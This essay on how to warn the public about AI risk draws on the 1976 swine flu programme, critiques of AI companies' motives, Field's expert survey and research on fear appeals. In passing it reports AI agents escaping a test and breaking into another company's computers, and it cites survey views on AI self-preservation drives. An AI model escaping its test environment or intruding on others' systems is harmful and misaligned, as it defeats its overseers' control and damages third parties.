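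A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, but few warnings about AI can be checked by a set date. If a campaigner says that AI may end human control "soon", no date will prove her wrong, though listeners may stop believing her as time passes. Giving a date makes a warning easier to trust but riskier to make. The researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 warned that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and critics will remember that in 2030.

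### When prevention works

Successful prevention can look exactly like a false alarm. The CDC's staff anticipated this in 1976. One of them described a "no-win situation" to Neustadt and Fineberg, in which people would be furious if a pandemic came and they couldn't get injections, but would accuse the CDC of wasting money and crying wolf if no pandemic came.

The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits. Very little failed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a fraud. The danger may have been partly exaggerated, since some countries that spent far less also had few failures.

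As that comparison between countries shows, telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm requires evidence from people who were exposed to the danger without the protection. We know the swine flu programme did not prevent a pandemic because about 170 million Americans never had the vaccine and didn't catch swine flu either. If a company delays an AI system for six months of safety work and nothing goes wrong, that outcome alone doesn't show what the delay achieved. But if the company publishes the failures it found and fixed, outsiders can judge whether they were serious.

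It is difficult to show that precautions against a slow harm have worked. If a government accepted slower growth to preserve its citizens' influence over the state, the country would look much as it did before. The government's best evidence would be a neighbouring country that had taken fewer precautions and whose citizens had visibly lost some of that influence.

### Whether to believe AI companies

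Sencer did not sell vaccines, but many of the people who warn about AI lead companies that sell it. According to the Seismic Foundation, the public doubts that the large AI companies have its best interests at heart.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, thinks warnings of extinction serve the AI companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with the tobacco industry's response to evidence against smoking. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to call for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better strategy in talking about extinction, because it makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who build such dangerous systems can control them. He points out that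 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but did not pause their own work.

Kayser-Bril's account of the motive is partly guesswork, as he more or less concedes when he says the executives probably just noticed that the story worked. His claim that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms is easier to check. The warnings did not reduce concern about those harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but these tested the public, and Kayser-Bril is mainly worried about politicians. He also writes that Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in 2023 and later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. But the Act that became law in 2024 included duties for the makers of the most capable models, which the Commission's original proposal had lacked, so if the warnings were meant to keep regulators away, they did not work very well in Europe.

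Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, believes Dario Amodei is sincere about the danger, but notes that he was not worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares. Anthropic went public two months later. Karpf also doubts that evaluators placed inside AI companies would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and says that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the law puts them there. Amodei's November proposal to write embedded evaluators into law addresses some of these concerns but leaves open who would pay them.

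Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the warnings are sincere but have made things worse. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI within months. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this account, people who heard that AI would be immensely powerful set out to build it. The history gives the argument some support, though other companies would probably have built such systems a little later.

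None of these arguments is relevant to whether AI is dangerous. A company's interest is a reason to look for people who give the same warning without sharing that interest, and there are plenty of them. Geoffrey Hinton no longer works for Google, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. In 2024 they and 23 co-authors, most of them academics, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. Academics have interests too, such as research grants and attention, but they would not lose a product if governments restricted the largest AI systems. A campaigner facing a suspicious audience would therefore do better to quote Bengio than Amodei.

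### How far experts agree

She should also admit that experts disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI systems | 51% |
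| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

The 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of these experts must have agreed with both statements. They evidently thought that people exaggerate the risk and that researchers should still take it seriously, so quoting either figure alone would mislead an audience.

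Field found that the experts' answers fell into two groups. Some think of AI as a tool, comparable to other software, and tend to believe people can switch it off. Others think of it as an agent, more like a new species. So experts also reason from different comparisons, and a campaigner who calls AI a weapon unknowingly adopts the tool view, since weapons don't have aims of their own.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, and those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worrying about AI may also lead people to read more about it.

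Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and some of them came from an AI safety fellowship, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. The percentages are also becoming dated, because AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures since 2024, when some experts thought general AI was too distant to worry about. One respondent made a comment that has held up better, saying that the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that accumulate slowly.

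### Fear and helplessness

Even a trusted messenger may lose an audience by talking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor results of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, a psychological theory from the 1980s which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and clinging to their existing beliefs. They conclude that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" attracts attention but then leads most people to dismiss the message. They also suggest that much of the population may be inherently unable to engage with such a message. That claim is too strong, since most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about exactly this danger.

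The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a different explanation in 1992, the extended parallel process model. It works as follows:

1. Someone hears a warning and judges how severe the danger is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it.
2. If it frightens them, they ask whether anything would help (response efficacy) and whether they could do it themselves (self-efficacy).
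3. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger by acting.
4. If either answer is no, they try to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or blaming the messenger.

Both theories can explain why people turn away from extinction warnings. If Seismic is right, campaigners should stop mentioning extinction, but if Witte is right, they should keep mentioning it and add something useful that people can do.

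*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, most of them from research on health and safety. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was stronger when the messages told people they could do something effective.

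Mentioning death did not make frightening messages less effective. Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned it, and the researchers tested three predictions from terror management theory about when this should help or hurt. The data supported none of them. The researchers also found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Even frightening messages without advice had some effect, which counts against the strongest version of Witte's model as well.

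Peters, Ruiter and Kok defend the stricter version in *Threatening communication*. They counted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. There were only six, so their data are cleaner than those of Tannenbaum and colleagues but much more limited. Both analyses support giving people something effective to do along with the warning.

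People who hear about cancer can book a screening, but they can't protect themselves from AI in a similar way. They can only join others in pressing a government or company to act, and they may reasonably doubt that their letters will matter. This may explain the low score of extinction messages in Seismic's test better than fear of death does. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same extinction warning and adding a specific request for one of them.

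Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear works better for an action people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for one they must repeat. That is a problem for slow-building risks, which need years of attention. Fear might get people to support a law that creates a permanent inspectorate, but it is unlikely to get them to carry out monthly inspections themselves.

### May a useful comparison mislead?

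Suppose a campaigner knows that AI does not spread like a virus, but finds that people sign her petition when she says it does. The argument for letting her continue has five premises:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe, and public pressure would make one less likely.
2. A comparison that misdescribes how AI causes harm would create more pressure than an accurate one.
3. People would press for measures that actually reduce the risk.
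4. Misleading them would do less harm than the catastrophe it helps to prevent.
5. It is permissible to mislead people when the other four premises are true.

Many experts accept the first premise, though a large minority in Field's survey think the risk is overstated. The second premise is a guess, because nobody has published a test of an AI warning with and without a comparison.

The third premise is the weakest. People choose remedies to fit the mechanism they have in mind, so a false idea of the mechanism tends to lead them to the wrong remedy. Voters who think AI spreads like a virus may demand that their government keep foreign systems out, which would do nothing about a domestic company that hands its decisions to machines. A false picture might happen to suggest the right policy, but then the campaigner could probably have argued for that policy directly.

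The swine flu programme provides evidence on the fourth premise. Officials knew that some elderly people would die of unrelated causes shortly after their injections. They did little to prepare the public for this, partly because they feared that fewer people would come forward. In October 1976 three people over 70 died after visiting the same Pittsburgh clinic, reporters began a national count of deaths, and nine states suspended vaccination. After that, fewer people said they wanted the vaccine. The news of the deaths did more damage because officials had not warned people to expect them.

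Moral philosophers disagree about the fifth premise. Those who judge actions only by their results will accept it, but a follower of Kant will reject it because misleading people uses them for a purpose they haven't agreed to and denies them the chance to decide for themselves. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok proposed asking whether a deceiver could defend the deception in public to reasonable people. A misleading comparison between AI and a virus would be hard to defend at a town meeting on the grounds that people wouldn't have listened otherwise.

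Neustadt and Fineberg similarly complain that Sencer acted as a salesman to his elected superiors when he should have been a technician who set out the evidence and let them judge. People expect a campaigner, unlike a civil servant, to take a side. But if she speaks as an expert, she knows more than her listeners can check, so she has some of the civil servant's duty. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for people who work on existential risk, derives a duty of care from this gap in knowledge.

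Deception is easiest to justify in an emergency. Few people would blame a man who saw a bomb and shouted "gas leak" to clear the building, because his hearers do the right thing at once and can learn the truth outside. With a slow-building danger, people would have to keep doing the right thing for twenty years, through elections and recessions, while opponents pointed out that the claim was false. So even if deception is sometimes permissible, the emergency argument doesn't justify it for slow-building AI risk.

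Communicators can still simplify. Every comparison leaves something out, and the CAIS statement doesn't describe a mechanism, so it can hardly misdescribe one. To check a comparison, a communicator can tell somebody the most important difference and see whether that person still accepts the conclusion. Unlike "AI will spread like Covid", the claim "Covid showed that governments put off cheap preparations" passes this test because it doesn't depend on AI being a disease.

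### A warning rewritten

Here is a poor warning of a familiar kind:

> AI is the next pandemic. It is spreading out of control, and unless we wake up it will kill us all.

A warning that simply likens AI to a pandemic doesn't specify what the two have in common, so a listener may think of contagion or lockdowns. It also treats a disputed risk as certain and frightens people without telling them what to do beyond paying attention.

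A message that Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends is a useful guide to a better version. In July and August 2026 this American research firm had conservative and liberal focus groups react to AI messages moment by moment. It reports that one sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. The sequence begins with present problems such as jobs and privacy, continues with emerging ones such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and only then turns to catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so this is a lead rather than proof. The rewritten warning borrows the idea of putting a real incident in front of the request:

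Experts warned of a pandemic for years before Covid, and most governments put off cheap preparations because nothing had happened yet. Many AI researchers fear that we are making the same mistake with AI, though they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. AI may never produce a clear event, like an outbreak, that prompts us to act. The danger could grow for years while AI goes on being useful, and small failures may be the only warning we get. In July 2026, a company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. Readers can ask their representative in Congress for a law that makes AI companies report such failures to the government within three days.

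The shared feature is delay, the main difference is that there has been no outbreak, and the action is to send one letter about a rule that a legislature could realistically pass. Someone who resents lockdowns can agree with all of it. This version is more than five times as long as the original, so a campaigner with room for only one sentence should keep the last one.

The request suits a danger that causes failures as it builds. It would do little against a gradual loss of influence, in which every system works as its owner intended. For that danger, the campaigner could keep the comparison, drop the incident and ask instead for something like yearly official figures on how much government revenue still comes from people's work.
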